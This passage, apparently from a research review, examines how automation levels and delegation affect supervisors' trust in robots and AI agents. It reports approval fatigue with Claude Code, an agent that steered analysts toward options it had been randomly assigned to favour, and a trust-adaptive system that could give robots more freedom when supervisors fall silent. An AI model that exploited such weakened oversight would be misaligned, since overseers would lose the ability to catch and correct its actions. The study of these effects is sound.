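If supervisors can stop a machine's errors only at low levels of autonomy, errors should damage trust more at high levels. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, tested this with a simulated smart home. They collected 324 responses online but removed many that looked careless or fake. That left about 128, or roughly eight for each of the 16 versions of the experiment.

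The house had four levels of autonomy. Depending on the level, it only obeyed commands, made suggestions, asked permission before acting, or acted without telling anyone or letting them stop it. In some versions it repeatedly worked against the user, for example by switching off lights the user had just switched on. The researchers call these events conflicts.

Conflicts reduced average trust from 6.3 to 5.7, and their effect depended on the level of autonomy (p < 0.001). People trusted the house with the most autonomy about as much as the one that only followed commands when there were few or no conflicts, but significantly less when there were several. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts damage trust more at higher levels of autonomy, and recommend that a smart home reduce its autonomy when errors are likely.

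However, people on average trusted the house that only made suggestions the least, so trust did not fall steadily as autonomy rose. Even with several conflicts, they trusted the house that acted on its own significantly more than the one that made suggestions, and not significantly less than the one that asked permission.

The published statistics are also inconsistent. The researchers report differences between levels within the two conflict conditions. If the groups were of equal size, these differences are together almost twice as strong as the overall analysis allows.

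The comparison is also flawed because a conflict was a different event at each level. An unwelcome suggestion is a nuisance, and a user can refuse an unwelcome request for permission, but a house that acts on its own carries out the unwelcome action without asking. At the lowest level the house made no decisions, so it is hard to see how it could have caused a conflict. Even a clear result would show only that people lose more trust when an error has worse consequences, not that the same error reduces trust more simply because the machine had more control.

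Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, kept the level of autonomy the same and varied how the machine failed. In a simulator, 122 students took seven trips in a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. On the fourth trip, the car met a construction hazard and either avoided it, sounded an alert for the driver to take over, or did nothing.

Trust rose over the first three trips. After the fourth, it fell among drivers who had to take over and among those whose car did nothing, with no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.23). Yet 98 per cent of the drivers who heard the alert avoided a crash, compared with 38 per cent of those who got no warning. Trust recovered slowly over the last three trips, which went smoothly, but did not return to its earlier level.

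With about 40 people per group, Mishler could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the crashes may have reduced trust somewhat further. But both groups had learned that the car couldn't cope with the hazard, and this seems to have mattered more than whether it warned them in time. If supervisors on a rig reacted the same way, a robot that hands back control when it can't cope would lose about as much trust as one that fails without warning, although it is much safer to work with.

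### Which failures do the most damage

Some failures look worse than others. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people a video of a robot arm whose job was to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after watching, participants bet two dollars on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers turned these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

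| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle over the table without gripping it | −3.4 |
| Froze on its way to pick up the bottle, then gave up | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.2 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is fairly weak, because the p-value rose from 0.034 to 0.068 after a correction for the number of tests. Also, 42 per cent of the viewers who saw the robot wrongly throw away the thermos thought it had done its job.

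Other viewers noticed a mistake but gave the robot credit for moving well. That could be a reasonable way to judge the arm, but it would be dangerous on the rig. A supervisor may keep trusting a robot that drives smoothly to the wrong tower and lose trust in one that fumbles with the hose in the right tower.

Seeing the robot succeed restored most of the trust lost after a failure. After two further videos in which the robot succeeded, 95 per cent of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen an outright failure still scored it lower, at 3.9 compared with 4.6 for everyone else. When the robot failed but then succeeded within the same video, Violette and colleagues detected no harm from the failure. The timing of a takeover can therefore affect a supervisor's trust, because someone who steps in as soon as the robot fumbles will not see it recover.

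A freeze seemed much less serious in an experiment with a physical robot. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people take turns with a robot to complete picture puzzles. Participants rated misplacing a piece or failing to pick one up as severe, but a 15-second freeze as mild. The freeze only delayed the puzzle robot, which then carried on, whereas the arm in the video failed because it abandoned its task. In a three-minute emergency, a 15-second delay would take up a twelfth of the available time and might itself count as a failure.

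Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied whether the robot acknowledged its errors. When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it said something might have gone wrong than if it carried on without acknowledging the error. Naming the exact error and correcting it was not significantly better than this vague admission. But words may repair some parts of trust better than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology restored people's view of a robot's communication more than their view of its competence.

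### One error rate, several levels of trust

Two machines can be wrong equally often but in different ways. Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated semi-autonomous car lost more trust when it missed an obstacle than when it gave a false alarm. A handover can similarly affect trust in a single machine, because it changes which errors the supervisor sees and whom they blame.

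Several experiments suggest that people blame a machine more when it has more autonomy. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes a study by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human working with it. According to an NC State news release about the study, participants usually blamed the autonomous robot if the human was only monitoring it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people judged cases in which a human and an AI were both involved in hacking bank accounts. When the AI had little agency, they mainly blamed the human, even if the AI did the hacking. When the AI had moderate agency, they mainly blamed whichever of the two did the hacking. All these participants were judging other people's conduct, and supervisors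 may be more lenient with themselves.

Suppose the assistant on the rig makes 20 decisions and gets four wrong, making it 80 per cent reliable. Yang's picture experiment gives a rough guide to how the supervisor's trust changes. It rises by 1.2 points after each correct decision, falls by 3.7 after an error that the supervisor stops, and falls by 5.0 after an error that goes ahead.

| What the supervisor sees | Calculation | Change in trust |
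|---|---|---|
| Level 5: stops three errors, approves one | 16 × 1.2 − 3 × 3.7 − 5.0 | +3.1 |
| Level 5: approves all four errors and takes half the blame | 16 × 1.2 − 4 × 2.5 | +9.2 |
| Level 7: sees the robots carry out all four errors | 16 × 1.2 − 4 × 5.0 | −0.8 |
| Level 10: finds out about two errors and takes the other two for successes | 18 × 1.2 − 2 × 5.0 | +11.6 |

The example shows that trust can rise or fall after a handover even when the robots' reliability stays the same. Trust rises most at level 10, where the supervisor knows least. The robots do the same things whether the supervisor approves all four errors or the robots act first and report afterwards, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from blame. However, the half share of the blame is an assumption, and figures from a picture test cannot predict anyone's trust in a firefighting robot.

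### What an experiment has to hold constant

To measure how control itself affects trust, researchers have to make the robot behave the same way whoever is in charge. It has to make the same errors at the same moments, not just err at the same rate, because a fumbled grip and a trip to the wrong tower don't reduce trust equally, and a success straight after a failure can restore the lost trust.

The consequences have to match as well, which is difficult when some supervisors can veto an action and others can't. If a supervisor prevents an error, the rest of the mission changes. Researchers can avoid this by using a robot that makes no errors, but then their results apply only to such robots. They could also use errors that no supervisor could spot in time, such as a jammed valve that nobody knew about.

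Supervisors in every condition also need the same information. In the oil-rig experiment, students heard which robot the assistant would pick only in the low-control mission. The assistant could have removed that difference by telling students in the high-control mission, after they had made their own choice, which robot it would have picked.

Blame is harder to deal with, because responsibility normally shifts along with control. Telling every supervisor that they are fully responsible, whatever the robot does, might remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers would do better to let responsibility vary and ask supervisors, after each success or failure, how much responsibility they assign to the robot and how much to themselves.

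## When the supervisor chooses how much to hand over

In most real operations, supervisors decide how much to hand over, based partly on how much they trust the robot. Their decision affects what they see the robot do, which in turn changes their trust. A supervisor who trusts the wheeled robot sends it to the east tower alone, sees it arrive and trusts it a little more. A colleague who doubts it steers it there with a joystick, and so never finds out whether it could have got there on its own.

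This loop can turn a chance early outcome into a lasting difference in trust. Suppose two supervisors start with the same moderate trust in a robot that succeeds on 90 per cent of calls. The first sees it fail on the first call and steers it by hand from then on, while the second sees it succeed and keeps delegating. A month later, the second has watched dozens of successes, but the first has still seen only the one failure. Their trust now differs partly because of how the first call went and partly because only one of them kept delegating, and a researcher cannot separate these effects using only a record of who delegated.

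### Eighteen points from nothing

Even if delegating had no effect on trust, supervisors who chose to delegate would trust the robot more than those who didn't, because more trusting supervisors are more likely to delegate. In an invented example, 50 of 100 supervisors have a trust score of 70 out of 100, and the other 50 have a score of 40. Eighty per cent of the more trusting half delegate, compared with 20 per cent of the less trusting half. Nothing in the mission changes anyone's trust, yet the supervisors who delegate have an average score of 64, and those who don't have an average of 46.

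| | Trust of 70 | Trust of 40 | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 40 people | 10 people | 64 |
| Kept control | 10 people | 40 people | 46 |

A researcher who surveyed these people only after the mission would find an 18-point gap between the groups. The entire gap is a selection effect, because people sorted themselves into the groups according to the trust they already had.

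Measuring trust before the mission and comparing supervisors who started at the same level removes the false gap if the questionnaire is accurate. In this example, everyone who started at 70 ends at 70, so no gap remains. But suppose the questionnaire puts one supervisor in five in the wrong half. Among the 50 people labelled trusting, those who delegate then average 68 and those who keep control average 55. The gap is also 13 points among the people labelled sceptical, so adjusting for measured trust removes only 5 of the 18 false points.

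Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not account for other confounders, such as the difficulty of the emergency. If a fire is small and the corridor is clear, a supervisor may be more willing to send the robot alone, and the robot is also more likely to do well. The supervisor then delegates more and ends up more trusting, both at least partly because the fire was easy.

### Trust set against self-confidence

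Lee and Moray studied these choices in the early 1990s using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave parts of the plant on automatic control or run them by hand, and they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant.

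Lee and Moray wrote in a 1994 article that operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when it didn't. An operator whose trust in a controller is 60 and whose self-confidence is 40 will tend to leave it on, while one with scores of 80 and 90 will tend to switch it off, despite trusting the controller more than the first operator does.

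Lee modelled the choices as a time series. The model uses an operator's trust and self-confidence, their recent use of a controller, and their lasting personal bias towards automatic or manual control to predict how much they will use that controller. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use of the plant's three automatic controllers. In a further experiment, the model also described operators' choices under different kinds of fault, and the personal biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation.

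These high percentages are for the whole model, which includes habit and personal bias as well as trust, so they do not show how much of delegation trust alone explains. An operator who leaves a controller on for twenty trials in a row, for example, is easy to predict from the previous trial. The model also predicts only use from trust, and does not estimate how using the automation affects trust.

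A supervisor may also hand over more control without trusting the robot more. After a drill that went badly, they may do so because they have lost faith in their own judgement. For the forecasters Dietvorst studied, choosing the statistical model also depended partly on how good they thought their own forecasts were.

Trust in the plant lagged behind the faults, so comparing trust just before and just after a change of control can be misleading. Suppose a controller fails on trial 5, the operator takes over on trial 7, and trust keeps falling until trial 10. Trust is lower on trial 8 than on trial 6, so the takeover appears to have reduced it, even though the fault caused the whole decline.

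In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. People's trust therefore affects what they see even while the machine is in charge. If a controller goes wrong on 20 of 100 trials and operators notice faults only when they check, a sceptic who checks 90% of the trials will notice about 18 faults. A trusting operator who checks 30% will notice about 6, so both will have evidence for the opinion they started with.

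### Changing modes on a slalom course

An operator who loses trust in a robot can be expected to hand over less control. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University tested this with a real robot in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), varying when its autonomous mode became unreliable. A later analysis of the same data, *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues), describes the set-up. Participants took the robot through a slalom course and could switch between its autonomous mode and one in which they shared control. After each wrong turn, an audio message told them how many the robot had made so far and what the penalty was.

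Drops in the robot's reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. But when Desai and colleagues put a range of robot, personal and scenario factors into a regression, participants' trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A regression cannot show why, but people who distrust a robot may intervene more, people who intervene a lot may conclude that the robot needs it, and people who steer badly may blame the robot.

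The researchers also deliberately set the workload high enough that participants needed the autonomous mode to finish in time and do their other task. This kept participants' attention on how well the robot drove itself, but it made their use of the mode a poor sign of trust.

Kaniarasu and colleagues counted 400 mode switches in the three conditions where reliability dropped. Only 39 followed a warning about a wrong turn. The other 361 must have had other triggers, perhaps an awkward bend, a free moment or an error that the participant saw coming. A researcher who treated every switch as a response to the robot's latest mistake would misinterpret about 90% of them.

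In the warned switches, participants who accumulated more warnings before switching reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of their time in full autonomy (0.42), so low trust did not stop people from delegating. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can no longer tell its failures from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. Another possible explanation is that the warning count reset to zero at every switch, so people who stayed in the autonomous mode longer had more time to accumulate warnings.

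A follow-up experiment by Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), measured trust during each run instead of relying on a questionnaire at the end. An early drop in reliability reduced trust at the time, but questionnaires after the run did not show the loss. A supervisor could therefore lose trust in the first minute, take over, see the robot recover and report high trust at the end. In a study with only a final questionnaire, that takeover would seem unrelated to distrust, or even seem to have raised trust. Hastie and colleagues measured trust only after each mission, so they could have missed such changes.

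The 2013 experiment also tested feedback about the robot's confidence in its own performance. The feedback changed how people allocated control but not how much they trusted the robot. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by co-author Holly Yanco, people with feedback made better choices about control but switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

If control affects trust, then anything that changes who is in control should also change trust, but here it apparently did not. The evidence is thin, though. Yanco lists 12 participants without feedback and 16 with it, and a study with groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The groups also differed in average age, at 37 and 22. Feedback might also have affected trust directly and cancelled out an effect of control, since the team's project summary on Grantome,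 a database of research grants, reports that status feedback can improve trust.

According to the same summary, operators who were less aware of the robot's situation trusted it more, perhaps because they noticed fewer of its mistakes.

### Fifteen times the odds, but no actual handover

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati reduced the selection problem in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) by comparing people with themselves. They recruited 56 people from the Politecnico di Milano, most studying computer science and engineering. Each participant watched seven videos of everyday activities, answered a question about the order of events in each, and then saw an answer they believed came from an AI system. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject its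 help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully.

When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31). That would raise a 10 per cent chance of delegating fully to about 62 per cent. A person whose average trust was one point higher than somebody else's had about 80 times the other person's odds, though with a very wide margin of error. Such lasting differences between people make it misleading to compare delegators with non-delegators.

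Trust was still usually not enough to make people give up control. Participants rated their trust at 3 or 4 a total of 217 times, and in 172 of these cases (79 per cent) they chose to check the output or reject help. Even with trust at its maximum, they chose full delegation only 27 times out of 64. But checking took them no time or effort, because the future task was hypothetical. A supervisor with three minutes to put out a fire loses time with every check, and might delegate at a level of trust that these students considered too low.

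The odds of choosing more delegation also rose by about 22 per cent with each successive video, which would roughly triple them over the whole session, but trust showed no corresponding trend. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and mention learning, growing comfort and fatigue as possible reasons. Fatigue would be the most worrying in a supervisor, and it would look the same as growing trust if only delegation were recorded.

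Participants saw the next video and another AI answer whatever they chose, so the experiment can't show how delegation changes trust. It offers some evidence of how trust leads to delegation, but differences between videos could confound that result. If a video is easy and the system's answer is obviously right, people may trust the system more and also be more willing to delegate a similar task, without either causing the other.

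### The robot that lost points

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed 16 people who each completed 60 online rounds in a simulated hospital. In every round, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or drove it there by remote control, and also did a counting task. An unaided delivery earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. Driving the robot always earned 30.

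The robot succeeded on its own 75 per cent of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, compared with 30 for driving. It would have needed a success rate of about 87 per cent to match driving. Judged by points alone, participants who delegated most relied on the robot too much, although the points did not account for the effort of driving.

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model in which trust is a hidden state, either high or low. They used it to estimate how likely people are to delegate in each state, and how likely each event is to move them from one state to the other.

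| Estimate | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending the robot on a simple delivery | 100% | 51% |
| Chance of sending it on a complex delivery | 91% | 46% |
| Chance of high trust after it succeeds alone | 100% | 21% |
| Chance of high trust after the person drives it | 14% | 0% |

The researchers inferred the hidden state mainly from people's choices, so when somebody starts driving the robot and keeps driving it, the model's estimate of their trust falls. The last row therefore does not establish that taking control destroys trust, even though that is its literal reading. Mangalindan and colleagues themselves say that choosing manual control probably reflects low trust. The figure of 14 per cent must also rest on few cases, because people in the high-trust state hardly ever drove. The model's estimates did rise with participants' own trust ratings, which suggests that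 the estimates partly reflect trust, but this does not show whether the change in trust or the change in control came first.

The estimates also show how the loop can keep trust low. Somebody with low trust sends the robot on about half of the simple deliveries, it succeeds on three-quarters of those, and each success restores high trust about one time in five. The chance of regaining high trust in a given round is therefore 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.21, or about 8 per cent, so recovery would take about 12 rounds on average. If the same person had to send the robot every time, it would take about 6. The calculation leaves out the small chance that an explanation or apology after a failure restores trust. It also assumes that a success has the same effect on people who choose to delegate as on people who have no choice, which the experiment did not test.

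### Software that matches autonomy to trust

Some systems adjust a robot's autonomy to an estimate of the supervisor's trust, so trust and autonomy rise and fall together by design. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes one built for a simulated earthquake rescue, in which a person and two robots had to find victims, put out fires and prevent a gas explosion. Li and Zhang defined autonomy as the probability that a robot would stick to its own plan when an instruction contradicted it. At 0.9, the robot would obey only one such instruction in ten.

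The software estimated trust from the flow of messages. For instance, if people who trust a robot less tend to ask it more often what it is doing, a run of such questions lowers the estimate and makes the robot more obedient. If a second emergency kept the supervisor from sending messages, such a system could estimate high trust from the silence and give the robots more freedom just when nobody was watching them.

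Sixteen students tried this system and a version in which each robot's autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust the student had reported during practice. With the adaptive system, they rated their trust higher, prevented the explosion almost every time and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred it, though two wanted a manual override. But the adaptive robots also explained their decisions and tried to repair trust when it was low, so the explanations or the better results could account for the higher trust even if adapting the autonomy had no effect on it.

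The estimates such systems need are hard to make when the supervisor is far away. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, observe that existing models of supervisors' trust did not combine people's unequal responses to good and bad performance with the fact that they hear from the machine only occasionally.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

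The largest body of evidence on real delegation comes from software development. Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs programs for users. Users can approve each action beforehand (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or let the agent proceed and interrupt it if necessary (closer to level 7). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this choice changed as users gained experience.

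People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. When they approve every action, they rarely need to interrupt because they can stop a bad one before it starts. Once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

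An interruption is not a reliable sign of distrust. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases. In another 7 per cent, they had received enough help to carry on alone.

Anthropic says that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". That may be right, but Anthropic recorded what users did and didn't ask them about trust. It notes that the product required manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users getting round to changing the setting. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would explain some of the extra interruptions.

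Selection could produce the same rise even if no one changed their behaviour. Suppose 20 per cent of new users turn on automatic approval from the start and never turn it off, while the rest never turn it on. If the first group are 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, perhaps because they enjoy the product more, they will make up 40 per cent of the users who get there. Ruling this out would require following the same users from their early sessions to their late ones.

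The agent was also changing. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People might have intervened less because they trusted the agent more or because it made fewer mistakes. Anthropic argues that more than capability was involved, because the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. These stretches nearly doubled in about three months, to over 45 minutes, but shortened somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

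Convenience can also lead people to delegate. In separate data from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. If people handed over control only where they felt safe, one might expect the opposite. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

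Supervisors can in effect hand over control while still appearing to hold it, if they tire of approving requests and approval becomes a formality. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which they stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), yet the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they evidently had not come to trust everything it proposed. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, people blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

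Even experts can have less control over a decision than they formally hold. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a statistical analysis. 86 per cent of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. A study that classed these analysts as having kept control because the final decision was formally theirs would misclassify many of them.

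On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. This increase in delegation came from a changed setting, so it could have happened without any change in users' trust. If someone had measured trust before and after the switch, that would have been a much better test of whether delegation affects trust than the slow rise in delegation among experienced users.

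### When trust is both a cause and an effect

Even if an oil company recorded its supervisors' choices, the robots' results and the supervisors' trust before and after every mission, the usual method of comparing people with equal trust would misestimate the effect of delegation on trust over several missions. Trust between missions is both an effect of earlier delegation and a cause of later delegation, a problem statisticians call time-varying confounding.

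In another invented example, 100 supervisors start with a trust score of 50, and a coin toss decides who delegates on the first mission. The 50 who delegate see the robot succeed, and their trust rises to 60. The others stay at 50. On the second mission everyone chooses freely, and 80 per cent of those at 60 delegate, compared with 20 per cent of those at 50. Delegating on this second mission does not change anyone's trust.

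At the end, the supervisors who delegated on the second mission have an average trust of 58, and the others have 52. The second handover seems to have added 6 points, although it added none. If the researchers compare only supervisors who had the same level of trust after the first mission, this false effect disappears, but so does the real 10-point effect of the first handover. Everyone who had a trust of 60 after the first mission still has 60 at the end, and everyone who had 50 still has 50, so the first handover appears to have made no difference.

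Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with patients whose treatment depends on how they responded to earlier treatment. One solution is to give more weight to people who made unlikely choices, such as a trusting supervisor who kept control, so that the weighted groups resemble each other before each decision. This works only if the researchers have measured every important influence on both delegation and later trust, including workload, self-confidence and task difficulty. Lee's experiments come closest to meeting this requirement, because they collected repeated ratings of trust and self-confidence alongside real choices. Anthropic's records contain millions of interactions but no ratings of trust.

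Weighting also requires enough people who made the unlikely choices. Chiatti's participants gave a trust rating of 2 or below on 175 occasions and chose full delegation on 3 of them. In the model of the delivery robot, people with high trust never drove on a simple delivery. Weighting cannot show how keeping control would have affected those people's trust, because there are no such cases to weight. To find out, researchers would have to assign some trusting supervisors to keep control and some sceptical ones to give it up.

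## Letting the machine act without approval when time is short

Supervisors need time to decide how much control to hand over. If a fire door will close in ten seconds and the supervisor needs fifteen to check the robot's proposal, a robot that waits for approval will not get through in time. Some engineers therefore argue that designers should let machines act without approval in such cases. The few studies of how this affects trust suggest that people accept a machine acting without approval if it is always right, but tend to lose trust in it if it is sometimes wrong.

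### When waiting for approval means doing nothing

The principle of human-centred automation holds that a human must always have the final say. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, points out in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) that this rules out level 6 and above on the ten-level scale. He has argued since the 1990s that the principle should have exceptions. He proposes situation-adaptive autonomy, in which authority moves between human and machine as the situation changes, and the machine may operate at level 6 or higher if safety requires it.

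Inagaki's argument in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) depends on how much time people have. He notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and pilots are supposed to respond within 5 seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash. Inagaki also quotes William Rouse's 1988 observation that someone with enough time to instruct and monitor a machine could probably do the job without it.

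In the earlier example, an assistant picks the right robot 70 per cent of the time. A supervisor who catches half of its mistakes raises that to 85 per cent, but only when they answer in time. If sending the wrong robot is no worse than sending none, requiring approval produces more successes than automatic action only if the supervisor answers in time on at least 82 per cent of occasions (70 divided by 85). If the wrong robot does as much harm as the right one does good, that threshold falls to 57 per cent.

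Inagaki worked out the argument in most detail for an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, but continue if it is above V1, because too little runway remains to stop. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the warning, judge whether it is genuine and begin to stop. According to Inagaki's chapter in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999), about one rejected takeoff in a thousand ends in an overrun, and 58 per cent of those overruns follow a decision to stop above V1.

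Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, compares the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer decides. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, even allowing for delays and mistakes, presumably because a pilot may recognise a false warning. Once it is too late for either to stop safely, the computer should decide, because continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed and human judgement can only add errors. Between these points, who should decide depends on the situation.

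Inagaki and two colleagues also tested this in a flight simulator. Some takeoffs under manual control ended in overruns, even when a display showed an explicit "Go" or "Abort" message, but none did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff. On the rig, too, waiting for approval makes sense only if the supervisor might know something that would change the decision.

### Four ways to brake a car

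*Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) applied the same idea to a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The cruise control can brake at up to 0.2G, where 1G is the acceleration due to gravity. In the simulation, both cars are travelling at 100 km/h when the one in front brakes at 0.4G. The cruise control brakes gently for a second before it detects that this will not be enough.

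The table shows four ways the car could respond next. The last two columns give the number of collisions in 5,000 simulated trips, depending on the distance between the cars.

| Level | What the car does | 80 metres apart | 50 metres apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sounds an alert and leaves the braking to the driver, who can brake at 0.5G | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| 6 | Sounds an alert, waits two seconds for the driver, then brakes at 0.4G | 0 | 1,280 |
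| 6.5 | Sounds an alert and brakes at 0.4G at the same moment | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Brakes at 0.4G and tells the driver some seconds later | Not simulated | Not simulated |

The two-second wait explains why level 6 prevents a collision at 80 metres but not at 50. The following calculation uses the published speeds and braking rates but is not the researchers' own. The car in front needs 98 metres to stop. If the driver behind does nothing, their car needs about 126 metres at level 6.5 and 149 at level 6, so the gap shrinks by about 27 metres at level 6.5 and 51 at level 6. At level 6, a car that starts 50 metres behind therefore hits the one in front, at little more than 10 km/h.

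Waiting only one second would prevent these collisions, but Inagaki and colleagues doubt that is long enough for somebody to hear an alert, understand it and act. Even the most vigilant drivers in their model take about 1.5 seconds to brake, so a one-second wait would not give them time to use their veto.

The poor result for level 4 depends heavily on the model's assumptions about drivers. In the model, drivers become less vigilant during a long run of smooth driving, until they stop responding to alerts altogether. Of the 1,300 collisions at 80 metres, 1,232 involved these drivers, and the rest involved drivers who panicked. The simulation doesn't show whether real drivers behave this way.

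The simulation also leaves out false alarms. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there could cause a crash, and at level 6.5 the driver has no chance to prevent it.

Automatic braking may also make drivers less vigilant. Suppose drivers who know they must brake for themselves stay vigilant through twice as many smooth stretches. With the cars 50 metres apart, level 4 then leads to 19 collisions, compared with 1,280 at level 6. Level 6.5 still leads to none, because it doesn't depend on the driver.

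The best level of automation also depends on the goal. Inagaki's 2003 chapter describes a simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear power plant, in which operators and automation had to shut off the flow of coolant through a pipe. They completed the procedure fastest on average at level 6, but the operators' mental load was lowest at level 7.

### Acting and announcing it at once

The car brakes equally early at levels 6.5 and 7, but at level 7 the driver may not know why it is slowing sharply until the message arrives. Inagaki, Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5 to the scale in 1997 to avoid such "automation surprises" without delaying an essential action. On the platform, a level 6.5 robot would announce as it set off that it was leaving for the east tower.

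An announcement helps only if the supervisor takes it in. Inagaki was driving on an expressway near Tokyo in a car with lane-keeping assistance. Based on his steering, the system classified him as not actively driving, and a voice warned him that it would return the steering to him. He heard the voice but missed the message, so he expected the system to steer at the next bend, and the car went straight across the lane boundary.

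That takeover was at level 6, with a few seconds' notice, and nobody had confirmed that the driver was ready. A supervisor dealing with several alarms could just as easily miss an announcement that the robot was leaving, though the robot would at least be doing the job.

### Trust in a machine that allows no intervention

*Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) examined how people's trust changed when automation took safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust did not decline if the automation was 100 per cent reliable, though people tended to lower their trust ratings if it was highly but not entirely reliable.

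The result for perfect automation counts against the idea that losing influence over a machine is enough to reduce trust in it. The result for imperfect automation is harder to interpret. Itoh and colleagues also found that errors reduced trust in general, so the lack of a veto may not have contributed to the fall. Yang and colleagues cite a 2000 article by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh on managing faults under time pressure, among other work, as evidence that trust rises after automation succeeds and falls after it fails.

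Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if it was right. Suppose the supervisor thinks the fire is in the north tower, and the robot correctly goes east. The robot's decision looks like a mistake until the supervisor learns where the fire is. Such disagreements are probably more common in an emergency, when people have had little time to work out what is happening.

Above level 5, the supervisor may discover the disagreement only once the robot is on its way. Itoh and colleagues conclude that operators need to understand the situation well to accept automation with this much authority. An announcement that includes the reason ("heat sensors show fire in the east tower") might therefore protect trust better than one that gives only the robot's destination.

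### How soon people rely on an alert again

Inagaki and colleagues tested whether one failure would teach people to stay alert. They had 20 students each drive 17 trials of about three minutes in a driving simulator. Traffic was heavy, and the cruise control could not brake hard enough if the car in front slowed sharply.

In the first three trials, the students had to decide when to brake without an alert. In trials 4 to 10, a correct alert sounded as soon as the car in front braked hard. In trial 11 the alert failed to sound. In trial 12 it failed again for half of the students, and in the last five trials it worked for everyone.

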